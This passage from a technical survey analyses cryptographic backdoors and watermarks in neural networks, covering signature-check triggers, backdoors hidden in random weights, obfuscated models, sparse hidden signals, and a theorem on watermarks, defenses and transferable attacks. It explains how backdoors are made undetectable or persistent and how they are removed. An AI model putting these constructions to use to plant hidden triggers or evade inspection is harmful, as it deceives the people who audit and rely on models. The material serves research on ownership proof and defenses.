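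The guarantee doesn't carry over to a photo classifier, which, unlike a pseudorandom function, a thief can distill.

### Triggers made from signatures

Adi and colleagues' network memorizes a fixed list of triggers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* instead adds a check that recognizes triggers by a rule, so the planter can turn any input into a trigger.

A simple version uses a checksum. Suppose an input has 10,000 numbers divided into 100 groups, and the planter picks a secret bit for each group. The check passes if, in every group, the count of non-negative numbers is odd where the secret bit is 1 and even where it is 0. An arbitrary input passes with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but the planter can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one number per group. However, anyone who knows the groups can work out all 100 secret bits from a single trigger and then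 make more triggers.

A digital signature solves that problem. The planter holds a secret signing key, and the network contains the matching verification key, which can check signatures but not produce them. The network treats its input as three parts: the main content w, a bit y for the desired answer, and a string σ. It then computes

h̃(w, y, σ) = the answer given by y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y),

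h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise,

where h is the ordinary classifier. If a bank uses the classifier to approve loans, the signature could sit in the least significant digits of an application, where the change would look harmless.

This backdoor is black-box undetectable, meaning that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from the ordinary classifier using queries alone. To find an input on which the two differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. Even someone who reads the code can't find such an input, but they may well find the circuit that checks signatures and conclude that the model has a backdoor. White-box undetectability is a stronger property, which requires that no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one even with access to all the weights.

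The construction is also non-replicable, meaning that an observer who has the planter turn many inputs into triggers is no better at making a new trigger than someone who has seen only the model. In the proof, someone with no triggers replaces the model's verification key with their own, so they can sign as many triggers as the observer wants. If the observer then produces a new adversarial input, it can't contain a new valid signature, because that would be a forgery. It must be a natural adversarial example, which also works on the original model.

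Non-replicability resembles the unforgeability that Adi and colleagues require. In their scheme, the owner uses up a set of triggers in each dispute, whereas a signing key lets the owner make new ones indefinitely. A judge could even choose the challenges by picking w, drawing y at random and asking the owner to sign the pair. An unrelated two-class network should give the requested answer about half the time, so it would pass 128 challenges with a probability of roughly 2⁻¹²⁸.

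This test needs two precautions that the theorem doesn't provide. The owner needs a dated commitment to the verification key, as with a trigger set. The signature scheme should also allow only one valid signature per message. Otherwise a dishonest claimant could sign the same message many times and submit whichever signature happens to push an unrelated network toward y. Ordinary signature schemes may allow this because they are designed to prevent forgery by people who don't have the signing key.

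Kaneko's argument against secret trigger rules doesn't apply to these constructions, because the planter writes the rule into the weights or the randomness of training rather than teaching it through labeled examples. Even for rules learned from labels, Kaneko's result is about recognizing triggers, and a thief who can recognize every valid signature still can't produce one.

### A backdoor in the random weights

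To get white-box undetectability, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* turns to much simpler networks. One of them, based on random Fourier features, has a single hidden layer of cosines:

h(x) = sign of Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the products. The developer draws each gᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest developer picks a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is extremely close to a half-integer such as 3.5. Adding k to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by an odd multiple of π, and

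cos(θ + π(2j + 1)) = −cos θ.

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer flips.

The rigged vectors look like ordinary Gaussian noise. Telling the two apart would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The developer can follow the prescribed training algorithm and data, and tamper only with the random numbers.

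This backdoor would make a poor watermark. A trigger is x + k, so anyone who sees both an input and its triggered version can subtract one from the other and learn the key. A label flip is also weak evidence, because someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples in this network, an observation that *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) credits to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The developer can therefore hide the backdoor without gaining any ability that a judge could treat as proof.

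### How far the persistence theorem goes

The signature check tends to survive fine-tuning. Nobody without the signing key can put a valid signature into the training data, so the check rejects every training example. If the check's last unit outputs exactly zero for rejected inputs, small changes to the check's weights don't affect the network's answers. The gradient, which training uses to adjust each weight, is then zero throughout the check.

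*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* extends this to whole networks by placing three identical copies of a network side by side and returning the majority vote of their yes-or-no outputs. Changing one weight in a copy can alter only that copy's vote, so the majority stays the same. The units that count the votes also tolerate a small change to any one of their weights. Every derivative is therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged, whatever data the remover uses and however long they train.

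The theorem covers only gradient descent. A derivative measures the effect of changing one weight at a time, so the proof doesn't cover a remover who adds noise to all three copies at once. The proof also assumes that the loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs. The regularization that Shafieinejad and colleagues used penalizes the size of the weights directly, so it can change them even when the gradient through the outputs is zero.

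The theorem also freezes the ordinary classifier, so a buyer who tries to adapt the network to new data will find that training has no effect. That gives the buyer a strong reason to inspect the network. The buyer can then either keep one copy, replace its hard thresholds with smooth functions and resume training, or distill the network. For the cosine network, the paper leaves open whether a planter can make the backdoor persist under gradient descent.

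### Undetectable backdoors that are easy to remove

Suppose the signature in the loan example occupies the last few digits of each number in the application. The bank can destroy it by rounding every number before passing it to the model, with little loss of accuracy, and never learns whether there was a backdoor. The planter could respond with an error-correcting code that survives some rounding, but would then have to make larger changes to the application. When a task has the right structure, the methods of Goldwasser and colleagues remove even undetectable backdoors.

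Cohen and colleagues' marked programs have the opposite properties. Anyone can use the scheme's public detection key to confirm that a program carries the mark, but no computationally efficient attacker can remove the mark without ruining the program.

An owner mainly needs a watermark that is hard to remove, more than one that is hard to detect. A thief who already assumes that every commercial model is marked gains little from a test that confirms it. Hiding the mark still helps indirectly, because a thief who can't find it can't simply delete it or check that an attempted removal worked. But publishing a test for the mark would make it detectable, so the owner has to keep some information secret and may have to reveal it in the first dispute.

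### A signature check used as a watermark

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built the signature construction for image classifiers and tested it as both an attack and an ownership mark. In the attack, they hid a message and its signature in the lowest bits of an image's pixels. A valid signature reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.29% to 0.80%. A single wrong pixel stopped the trigger from working, so a defender could probably disable it by slightly compressing or blurring every image.

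The watermark used a checking circuit that ran alongside an ordinary network. The triggers were 100 pictures of handwritten digits with wrong labels, and an auditor held a signature for each. The network itself never learned these labels, so its accuracy didn't change.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Triggers matched without valid signatures | Triggers matched with valid signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
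| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 14% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 80.11% | 0% | 100% |

Ngo and colleagues prove that the mark survives any change to the classifier's weights, but this guarantee is weak because the proof assumes that the thief leaves the checking circuit alone. The circuit sits beside the classifier and overrides its output when a signature is valid. A thief with the files can disconnect the circuit and keep a classifier that works exactly as before.

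The thief may not even have to edit the model. The watermark tests used signatures of 2,420 bytes, or about 19,000 bits, while a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 color values to hide bits in, so the signature has to reach the model separately from the image. If the thief offers a web service that accepts only pictures, the signature will never reach the circuit and the owner's test will fail.

The paper also leaves open where the labels come from. The owner computes each trigger's label from the image and a secret key. If the circuit repeats this calculation, it has to contain the key, and a thief with the model can read the key. The owner can avoid this by including the label in the signed message, as the original construction does with y.

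Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that the mark doesn't survive distillation. They suggest limiting the number of queries or requiring users to authenticate, which could slow a customer who copies the model through its official service. But these measures don't help against the thief in the paper's own scenario, who steals the model with malware or through an insider and can then query it privately without limit.

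They also used the circuit to trace leaks. Each of 100 customers received a copy with its own key and its own labels for the same 100 triggers. On CIFAR-10, a copy matched another customer's labels 10.04% of the time on average and 23% at most. Random labels would produce about the same maximum, since the binomial formula predicts that roughly one of the 9,900 comparisons would have 23 or more matches. With a threshold of 29 matches, nobody would have been wrongly accused. But if the copies contain the same classifier and differ only in the check, two customers who compare their files can find the check and remove it.

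### Hiding the check in the network

An owner could avoid this by making the planted part inseparable from the rest of the network. Kalavasis and colleagues, Bogdanov and colleagues, and Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*) each give a construction that partly achieves this. All three constructions aim for white-box undetectability, but they cover different networks and let the key holder do different things.

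| | Kalavasis and colleagues | Choudhary and colleagues | Bogdanov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks covered | Any network, provided that developers normally obfuscate it before release | Pretrained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | Feedforward networks with whole-number inputs, a frozen random first layer and later layers that roughly preserve distances |
| Assumption | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions | No efficient test can find slightly higher variance along an unknown sparse direction (sparse PCA) | Standard lattice problems are hard |
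| What the key holder can do | Slightly change any input to get a chosen answer | Add one fixed pattern to images to get one target class | Find a second input with almost the same output as any given one |
| Evidence on removal | No experiments, as the construction is purely theoretical | Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor inconsistently | The theorem makes no claim about removal |

### Obfuscating the whole model

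Kalavasis and colleagues convert a trained network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscate the circuit and convert it back into a network. Before the obfuscation step, someone planting a backdoor adds a check for whether the lowest bits of the input contain a secret seed s and a valid signature of the remaining bits. The circuit stores G(s) rather than s, where G is a pseudorandom generator that stretches, say, a 128-bit seed into 256 bits that look random.

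Replacing G(s) with 256 truly random bits shows why nobody can detect the check. Because the generator is secure, no efficient test can detect the replacement. There are only 2¹²⁸ seeds for 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so almost certainly no seed produces the random string, and the check can never pass. The circuit then computes the same function as the clean one, and obfuscation makes the two circuits indistinguishable. The model with the backdoor therefore looks like an obfuscated clean model.

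The comparison with obfuscated clean models is essential. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* warned that obfuscation alone wouldn't give white-box undetectability, because an obfuscated network may look nothing like an ordinary one and would then attract suspicion wherever developers release networks without obfuscation.

An owner might not mind the suspicion. In principle, this is the strongest of the three ownership marks. A thief can't find a circuit to cut out, and obfuscating the model again preserves the triggers because they are part of what the model computes. The triggers are also non-replicable.

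The thief can still change the model's inputs. In the version for ordinary networks, the normal answer depends only on the input's high bits, and the low bits hold the seed and signature. Setting all the low bits to zero would disable the check without changing any normal answer. Kalavasis and colleagues say that planters can adapt the construction to resist proposed defenses, but the basic version does not resist this one.

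The watermark can also fail in repeated disputes. Every trigger has to contain the seed s, so a thief who learns one trigger can reject all later inputs with the same seed bits. Non-replicability prevents the thief from making a new trigger, but not from recognizing and blocking the owner's.

This kind of obfuscation currently takes too much computation to use in practice, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe constructions based on it as far from practical. Even if obfuscation were efficient, a thief could query the model on ordinary inputs and distill it into a copy without the check.

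### Hiding a sparse signal in noise

Choudhary and colleagues start from ordinary pretrained networks and change only the fully connected layers at the end. They choose a random direction s with few nonzero entries and replace some columns w of the weight matrix with

w̃ = w + η + ξ·s.

The vector η is random noise, and ξ is a random number that determines how strongly the column responds to s. The planter designs a faint pattern that, when added to an image, makes the earlier layers produce a signal along s. The altered columns pass the signal from layer to layer until it favors the target class.

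The undetectability proof compares the backdoored network with one that contains the noise η but not the signal ξ·s. Under a condition on how confidently the original network classifies its inputs, the noisy network gives the same answers as the original, so a fair detector has to accept it. Distinguishing the backdoored network from the noisy one then amounts to solving the sparse PCA problem.

The pattern caused networks to predict the target class for 93.5–99.6% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the architecture. Three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12 across three datasets, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

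The backdoored networks were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the originals, which is hard to reconcile with undetectability at these sizes. If the noisy reference network gives the same answers as the original, anyone who knows the original's accuracy can use test images to tell the backdoored network from the reference. If the reference also loses accuracy, the condition in the proof doesn't hold. The theorem describes what happens as the layers grow wider, so the experiments don't refute it, but they don't show that a network of ordinary size meets its guarantee.

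Removal may also be simple, because the planted signal lies entirely in the final layers and the earlier layers are unchanged from the original network. A remover can replace the final layers with randomly initialized ones and train them on clean images, using the old network's answers if the images have no labels. This removes the planted directions without finding them. The pattern would still disturb the output of the earlier layers, so the remover would have to check how the new layers respond to it.

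Choudhary and colleagues present their method as an attack. As an ownership mark, it has the same weakness as the cosine network, because comparing one image with and without the pattern reveals the pattern. A pattern that sends many images to one class is also weaker evidence than 100 random labels, because natural patterns can do the same. The hidden directions could be better evidence. An owner could commit to them before releasing the network and later show a judge that the weights vary too much along them. This test would still need an estimate of how often unrelated networks pass it.

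### A secret pair of inputs

Bogdanov and colleagues propose their backdoor as a possible proof of ownership. Their networks begin with a random matrix G that compresses n input numbers into m. Because G discards so much information, Gz is almost zero for some nonzero whole-number vectors z. Adding such a vector to any input barely changes the output. The developer generates G together with one of these vectors, while anyone else would have to solve a hard lattice problem to find an equally effective one.

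Suppose n = 1,000, m = 50, the entries of G have a standard deviation of 1, and the entries of z are all 1 or −1. For a typical z, the length of Gz is about √(nm) = 224. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible choices of z, so the best one makes Gz shorter by a factor of about 2^(n/m) = 2²⁰, with a length of about 0.0002. Ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the distortion added by later layers, the theorem implies that a stranger using an efficient algorithm can't find a z that makes Gz shorter than about 1.

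To prove ownership, the developer reveals z, and the judge queries the network twice to check that it gives almost the same output for z as for an input of all zeros. The secret works only once because this check reveals it, but Bogdanov and colleagues expect that a zero-knowledge proof could make the method reusable, and that such a proof could be efficient because the check is simple.

The backdoor is statistically undetectable, so even unlimited computing power doesn't help a detector much. The distributions of backdoored and honest networks differ by about √(m/n), again ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 0.22 in the example. Reducing this to 0.01 would require the first layer to compress its input by a factor of 10,000.

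The judge has to see numerical outputs, because two inputs with the same answer prove nothing if the thief's service returns only class names. With a trigger set, the judge needs only the class names.

Undetectability again does not protect a watermark against removal. Suppose a thief adds random noise to the first layer, 1% as large as the weights. The layer's response to ordinary inputs changes by about 1%, which a robust network should tolerate. But the length of Gz rises from 0.0002 to about 2.2, ten thousand times its former value. The theorem does not rule out a stranger achieving a length that large, so a judge who relies on it would have to reject the claim.

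A dated commitment to z would make the evidence much harder to destroy. If the developer fixed z before the suspect network existed, the judge can rule out that someone found it by searching that network. The judge then only has to compare the measured length with the value for an unrelated matrix, about 224, so a length of 2.2 would be overwhelming evidence. Even after adding noise half as large as the weights, the length would be about 112, compared with 250 for an unrelated matrix of the same scale. By the usual bound for sums of squared Gaussian variables, the chance of an unrelated matrix giving a value that low is less than one in 100 million. This calculation requires access to the first layer, and it doesn't cover a thief who replaces that layer or distills the network.

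The commitment can't stop someone who generated only a network's first layer from falsely claiming the whole network. The developer tampers only with how the first layer is generated, so the proof shows who generated that layer, not who trained the rest. Suppose a software library supplies random first layers and its author secretly keeps a vector z for each one. The author could later claim every network that others trained on top of those layers, with commitments older than any of the networks. Developers can protect themselves by generating their own random numbers.

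## The theorem of watermark, defense or transferable attack

Each result so far covers certain tasks or certain ways of planting a backdoor. Głuch and colleagues looked for one that holds for every task. According to their theorem, any yes-or-no classification task that a learner can master within a given budget has at least one of the following:

- a watermark that removers with a much smaller budget can't erase
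- a defense that catches harmful inputs from attackers with a much smaller budget
- a transferable attack, meaning a batch of ordinary-looking inputs that every model with a comparable budget answers badly

A task without a transferable attack would then have a watermark, a defense, or both. How much this matters in practice depends on the definitions and the budgets.

### The three protocols

A task consists of a distribution D of n-bit inputs and a ground truth h that labels each input 0 or 1. Neither side chooses the task, whereas Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose it. Everyone can draw labeled examples. The error err(f) is the share of inputs from D that a model f labels wrongly. For a batch x of q inputs and a list y of answers, err(x, y) is the share of wrong answers.

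A party's budget is a circuit size, meaning the number of logic gates needed for everything the party does, including training. Below, S_A is the budget of the planter or attacker, and S_B is that of the other party.

**Watermark.** The planter produces a model f and a batch x. The remover receives x and the full description of f, and returns answers y. The scheme must meet four conditions.

- Correctness: err(f) ≤ ε.
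- Uniqueness: someone with budget S_A who trains their own model can answer with err(x, y) ≤ 2ε.
- Unremovability: every remover with budget S_B has err(x, y) > 2ε.
- Undetectability: no remover with budget S_B can reliably tell x from a batch of ordinary inputs.

In a **defense**, the defender trains an accurate model f and shows it to the attacker, who replies with a batch x. The defender must accept ordinary batches. For any batch from an attacker with budget S_A, the defender must either flag it or have err(x, f(x)) ≤ 7ε.

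**Transferable attack.** The attacker sends a batch x and no model. Every opponent with budget S_B answers with err(x, y) > 2ε, and none can tell the batch from an ordinary one. (The main text of the paper gives the fooled opponents budget S_A, while the appendix gives them S_B. The theorem sets the two equal, so the difference only matters in the encrypted example below.)

With ε = 1% and 1,000 queries, an honest model makes about 10 mistakes. A suspect who makes more than 20 fails the watermark test, while a defense tolerates up to 70.

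### Marks that look like ordinary data

These watermarks need no list of assigned labels, because with two labels each query has only one possible wrong answer. This also means the planter has to hide the queries well, since a thief who recognizes one can correct the answer by switching it to the other label.

Abstract images fail this test, since even a small circuit can separate patterns of swirls from photographs. Głuch and colleagues nonetheless say the scheme of Adi and colleagues is undetectable in practice, which would be more plausible for mislabeled photographs. The October 2024 version of Głuch and colleagues' paper allowed inputs without a correct label but never counted an answer to one as an error, so a thief could have given any answers to 100 abstract images without making an error. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the watermark in the running example. An owner might still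 use abstract images successfully against a thief who doesn't filter queries, even in a task that has no watermark in the theorem's sense.

Unremovability requires every party with budget S_B to fail, including a developer who trains independently and never saw the owner's model f. The test therefore separates parties by budget rather than by whether they stole the model. It can prove ownership only if S_B is too small to train an accurate model. Adi and colleagues make a similar assumption when they define persistence.

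The 2024 version also describes how an owner could decide whether a model was stolen. After the test, the owner trains a new model, runs it on the same batch and compares its answers with the suspect model's. Many disagreements suggest theft. Głuch and colleagues note that this works only if a stolen model makes far more than 2ε errors. Otherwise, someone who knows the correct labels has to count the mistakes.

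### Marking against removal as a game

The proof turns watermarking into a game. The planter delivers f and x. A coin flip decides whether the remover sees x or an ordinary batch, and the remover answers it and may also flag it. On a planted batch, the remover wins by flagging it or by making at most 2ε errors. On an ordinary batch, the remover has to accept it and make at most 2ε errors. The remover also wins if f is inaccurate. The payoff is the remover's chance of winning:

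G = ½ · P[win on a planted batch] + ½ · P[win on an ordinary batch].

The remover tries to raise G and the planter tries to lower it. A remover who just repeats f's answers and flags at random wins about half the time.

Both sides may randomize. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that such a game has a value v, with

max over R of min over P of G(P, R) = min over P of max over R of G(P, R) = v,

where P and R range over randomized strategies. One randomized remover wins with probability at least v against every planter, and one randomized planter holds every remover to at most v.

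This closes the gap that Lukas and colleagues' results illustrated, where each of two attacks removed only the mark that the other left in place. A remover who picks one of the two attacks at random succeeds half the time against either mark, and a planter who picks one of the two marks at random limits either attack to the same success rate. Neither side can guarantee a better result, so the value of the game is ½.

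Every such game has a value, so comparing that value with a fixed threshold always produces a winner. Głuch and colleagues set the threshold at 19/24, or about 79%. The planter would win the two-by-two game by this standard, even though the thief erases the mark half the time.

### How a good remover becomes a defense

Suppose the value is at least 19/24. The defender can then use the equilibrium remover, the randomized strategy that guarantees this value, as follows.

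1. Train an accurate model f on labeled examples and publish it.
2. Receive a batch x.
3. Run the remover on f and x to get answers y and possibly a flag.
4. Flag the batch if the remover flagged it, or if y and f disagree on more than 3ε of the queries.

With ε = 1% and 1,000 queries, the defender flags a batch when the remover's answers differ from those of f in more than 30 places. Suppose the defender accepts an attacker's batch on which f makes more than 70 mistakes. The remover's answers differ from those of f in at most 30 places, so the remover makes more than 40 mistakes, over its limit of 20. A planter could therefore train f honestly, attach the attacker's batch and beat the remover. If the planter won this way too often, it would contradict the value of the game.

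That planter must fit both the training and the attack within its budget, so the appendix assumes that the task can be learned within the smaller of the two budgets. The informal theorem requires only that learning fit within the larger one, so the proven result covers fewer tasks than the informal version.

The resulting defense protects a model that the defender trained, but doesn't clean one bought from a stranger. The equilibrium remover is closer to what a buyer wants, because it also works on models from other people. If a small planter always delivers an accurate model, the remover wins on planted batches at least 14/24 of the time (about 58%). This is because ordinary batches contribute at most 12/24 to the payoff of 19/24, so planted batches, which count for half, must supply at least 7/24. But a buyer with the larger budget could train the network from scratch many times over, so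 this remover is of little use if removal is supposed to take fewer resources than learning.

### Why the remaining case splits in two

If the value is below 19/24, the planter has a randomized way to produce f and x that no small remover beats more than 19/24 of the time. The model f must also be accurate fairly often, because the remover wins whenever f is inaccurate.

The planter's batch could still be hard for everyone. If someone with the planter's budget can train a separate model that answers the batch correctly, the uniqueness condition holds and the planter has a watermark. If nobody can, failing the test is not evidence of theft. The planter can then discard f and send the batch alone, which makes it a transferable attack.

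Liu and colleagues' false ownership claims are a practical method similar to the theorem's transferable attack. Their adversarial images made a competitor's independently trained network give nearly all the planned wrong labels. The images don't meet the theorem's definition of a transferable attack, because adversarial training made a network resist most of them.

### The budgets

In the theorem, the planter of a watermark has budget S and the defender in a defense has a budget of order S. Their opponents, the remover and the attacker, each have less than about √S/log S. Both sides have the same budget, S, only in the transferable attack.

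The gap comes from the randomization. If each player in the game has budget s, there are at most (3s²)ˢ circuits of that size. Lipton and Young proved that a player can do nearly as well as with the optimal strategy by choosing uniformly among about s log s circuits, a number proportional to the logarithm of this count. One circuit that contains all of them and picks one at random has size about s² log² s. Setting this equal to S gives s ≈ √S/log S.

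For S = 10¹², the square root is a million and the logarithm is about 40 in base 2 or 28 in base e, so the weaker side gets 25,000 to 36,000 gates, ignoring constants. Including the constant from the mixing step lowers this to roughly 10,000. The 2024 version gave the weaker side only S^(1/√log S) gates, which is below 200, so the version Głuch and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025 was a large improvement.

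An owner who uses 10¹² gates gets a guarantee only against thieves who use about a forty-millionth as many. The fraction shrinks as models grow, to about one in 80 trillion at 10²⁴ gates. Real removal attacks use far more compute than this. The transfer-learning attack of Lukas and colleagues took about a quarter of the time needed to train from scratch. Experiments like this one fall outside the guarantee, so they neither support nor contradict the theorem.

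No watermark can withstand a thief with the owner's full budget, because uniqueness means that such a thief could train a new model that passes as unmarked. The theorem doesn't settle what happens for budgets between √S/log S and S. For example, a task might have neither a watermark that withstands a thief with half the owner's budget nor a defense against an attacker with half the defender's.

As a rule of thumb, Głuch and colleagues suggest that defenders use a budget of about T² against an attacker with budget T. If a procedure with that budget fails, they treat this as evidence that the task has a transferable attack. But the task might have a watermark instead, and one failed procedure doesn't prove that no defense exists.

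### What the proof guarantees

The informal definitions suggest that the schemes work nearly always. The appendix gives much weaker probabilities.

| Scheme | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The owner's model is accurate | At least 42% |
| Watermark | An independent developer with budget S passes the test | At least 87.5% |
| Watermark | A small remover passes the test | At most 79% |
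| Defense | The defender accepts an ordinary batch | At least 54% |
| Defense | A harmful batch gets through | At most 46% |
| Transferable attack | A given opponent makes too many errors | At least 12.5% |

A thief may pass the test 79% of the time and an innocent developer 87.5%, so the test would be of little use to a judge. Repeating it might widen the gap, but the proof doesn't cover a thief who sees several batches.

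The transferable attack has the weakest support. Its formal definition requires the probability of fooling an opponent to exceed a second parameter that limits detection. In the theorem, the probability is 12.5% and the parameter is 79%, so the attack doesn't meet the definition. The batch is also supposed to be hidden from opponents with budget S, but the argument shows this only for opponents with the smaller budget. A developer with budget S might answer the batch badly but notice that something was wrong.

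The proof also treats each input length n separately and shows that one of the schemes exists for each. The scheme can differ between lengths, so the formal theorem guarantees only that a single one of them exists for at least a third of all lengths.

### An encrypted circle

To show that transferable attacks can exist, Głuch and colleagues construct a task from points on a circle. A secret line through the center divides the circle in two, and a point's label depends on which side it falls on. Half the inputs are unencrypted points with unencrypted labels. The rest are encrypted points, and the correct answer to each is an encryption of its label.

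The encryption is fully homomorphic, which means anyone can compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Someone who has learned the dividing line from the plain points can therefore classify the encrypted points without seeing where they lie.

With constants dropped and ε = 0.01, the attack works as follows.

1. The attacker uses about 1/ε = 100 examples to locate the boundary with an error of about 1%.
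2. The attacker picks points from a narrow band around the estimated boundary, about 1% of the circle, and encrypts them.
3. The attacker mixes them with ordinary plain points, so that about half the batch is encrypted, as usual.

An opponent with a budget of 1/ε² = 10,000 can reduce its error on ordinary inputs to about 10ε² = 0.1%. But its mistakes lie near the boundary, where the attacker's points are, so it errs on about 0.001/0.01 = 10% of those points. The attacker's points make up half the batch, so the overall error is about 5%, above the limit of 2ε = 2%. The opponent can't tell that so many points are near the boundary, because encrypted points all look alike.

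The attack needs both plain and encrypted points. Without the plain points, the attacker would know the boundary only in encrypted form and couldn't choose points near it. The encrypted points keep the opponent from seeing that the inputs crowd near the boundary.

Because of the constants in the formal theorem, the attacker has a smaller budget than the opponents it fools only when ε is below about 7 × 10⁻⁸. The theorem gives the attacker a budget of 10³/ε^1.3 and the opponents 1/(100ε²). At ε = 0.01, these are about 400,000 and 100, so the attacker's budget is about 4,000 times the opponents'.

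The task also falls outside the main theorem, because a label has many valid encryptions and so the answers aren't simply 0 or 1. The example shows that transferable attacks are possible in a broader setting, but it doesn't prove that the theorem needs them as a third option for yes-or-no tasks.

Głuch and colleagues state in the 2024 version that a transferable attack rules out the other two schemes. The definitions don't quite support this. A defense may tolerate an error of 7ε, so an attack that causes an error of 5ε, as in the worked example, doesn't defeat it. Uniqueness concerns only the watermark's own queries, so an owner could still have a batch that independent models answer correctly, even if somebody else has a different batch that nobody can answer.

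### Transferable attacks and hard problems

The example uses encryption because transferable attacks are linked to cryptography. A strong transferable attack provides two sources of data, ordinary batches and attack batches, that differ but that no efficient test can tell apart. Someone who trains a model and knows the correct labels would count few mistakes on ordinary batches and many on attack batches. Cryptographers can build pseudorandom generators from such pairs of sources. Głuch and colleagues caution that this step may not carry over here, because producing the batches requires labeled examples of the task.

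The paper concludes that only computationally hard tasks have transferable attacks. This holds for attacks as strong as the one on the encrypted circle, but the main theorem's attack is too weak to support it. Putting that attack's probabilities into the paper's formula gives two sources that differ by at least about 5%, while an efficient test may separate them by up to about 40%. Many pairs of sources meet those conditions without any cryptography, so a fairly easy task could also count as having a transferable attack.

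### Tasks of limited complexity

The remaining examples concern classes with a bounded VC dimension d, the same measure of complexity as in Christiano and colleagues' results.

For these classes, Głuch and colleagues prove that a defense exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power. The defender trains f on N labeled examples, receives N queries, and runs Rejectron, an algorithm from *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020). For each query, Rejectron either gives f's answer or declines. It declines few ordinary queries, and whatever the attacker sends, it makes few mistakes on the queries it answers. The defender flags the batch if Rejectron declines more than ⅔ε of it. If the defender accepts the batch, f can be wrong on the declined queries and on at most about ½ε of the rest, so its total error is less than 2ε.

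The proof uses N = d log² d/ε³, which is polynomial but large. With d = 1,000 and ε = 1%, the defender needs about 50 billion labeled examples, and the batch contains as many queries.

They also describe a watermark for a class with VC dimension d. The inputs are the numbers from 1 to 100d², and exactly d of them have a positive label. The owner finds some numbers with positive labels, trains the model to label them negative, and uses either these or ordinary numbers as the test batch. The remover's budget is d/100, which is too small for the remover to learn the task.

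This example appears to fail the uniqueness condition. With d = 2 million, only one number in 200 million is positive. An innocent model that answers "negative" to everything is almost perfectly accurate, yet it gets every planted query wrong, just as the stolen model does. More training barely helps, because an independent developer is unlikely to have seen the particular positive numbers the owner chose. Innocent developers would fail about half the tests, while the paper claims they pass 98%.

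A different task, in which each of a million inputs has a random label (so d is one million), can support the conclusion. An owner with 5 million labeled examples knows over 99% of the labels. The owner flips 10 of these labels in the model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to test a suspect on those 10 inputs or on 10 ordinary ones. An independent developer with 5 million examples answers either batch almost perfectly. A thief with 10,000 examples has seen only about 1% of the inputs and usually can't tell which batch it is. Repeating the model's answers fails on the batch with flipped labels, and reversing them fails on the ordinary batch, so the thief passes only about half the tests.

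A defender with 20 million examples would almost certainly know every label, so an attacker would have nothing to exploit. The same task therefore has both a watermark and a defense, which can coexist because the watermark only has to work against a thief with 10,000 examples.

### From existence to real models

The theorem covers only two labels, so it doesn't apply directly to the ten-class classifier. It also gives no practical way to find the scheme whose existence it proves. With 25,000 gates, each player in the game may have up to about 10²³²⁰⁰⁰ circuits to choose from. Głuch and colleagues suggest replacing circuits with neural networks and using iterative methods that explore only part of a large game. They point to a much smaller game that Pal and Vidal solved in 2020, in which a simple adversarial attack and randomized smoothing are the best replies to each other. Głuch and colleagues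 report no experiments of their own.

The proof relies on the ability to check an answer being equivalent to the ability to produce a correct one. This holds for yes-or-no tasks but can fail for language models, because a person may recognize a good reply without being able to write one, or write one without being able to judge others. Głuch and colleagues therefore only conjecture that a version of the theorem exists for generative models.

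In a later paper on this difference, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Głuch and Goldwasser (2025) report proving that for some generative tasks, detecting adversarial inputs is strictly harder than using extra computation to correct the model's replies. This suggests that oblivious removal could be feasible where detecting triggers isn't, although the result concerns adversarial inputs in general and not planted marks.
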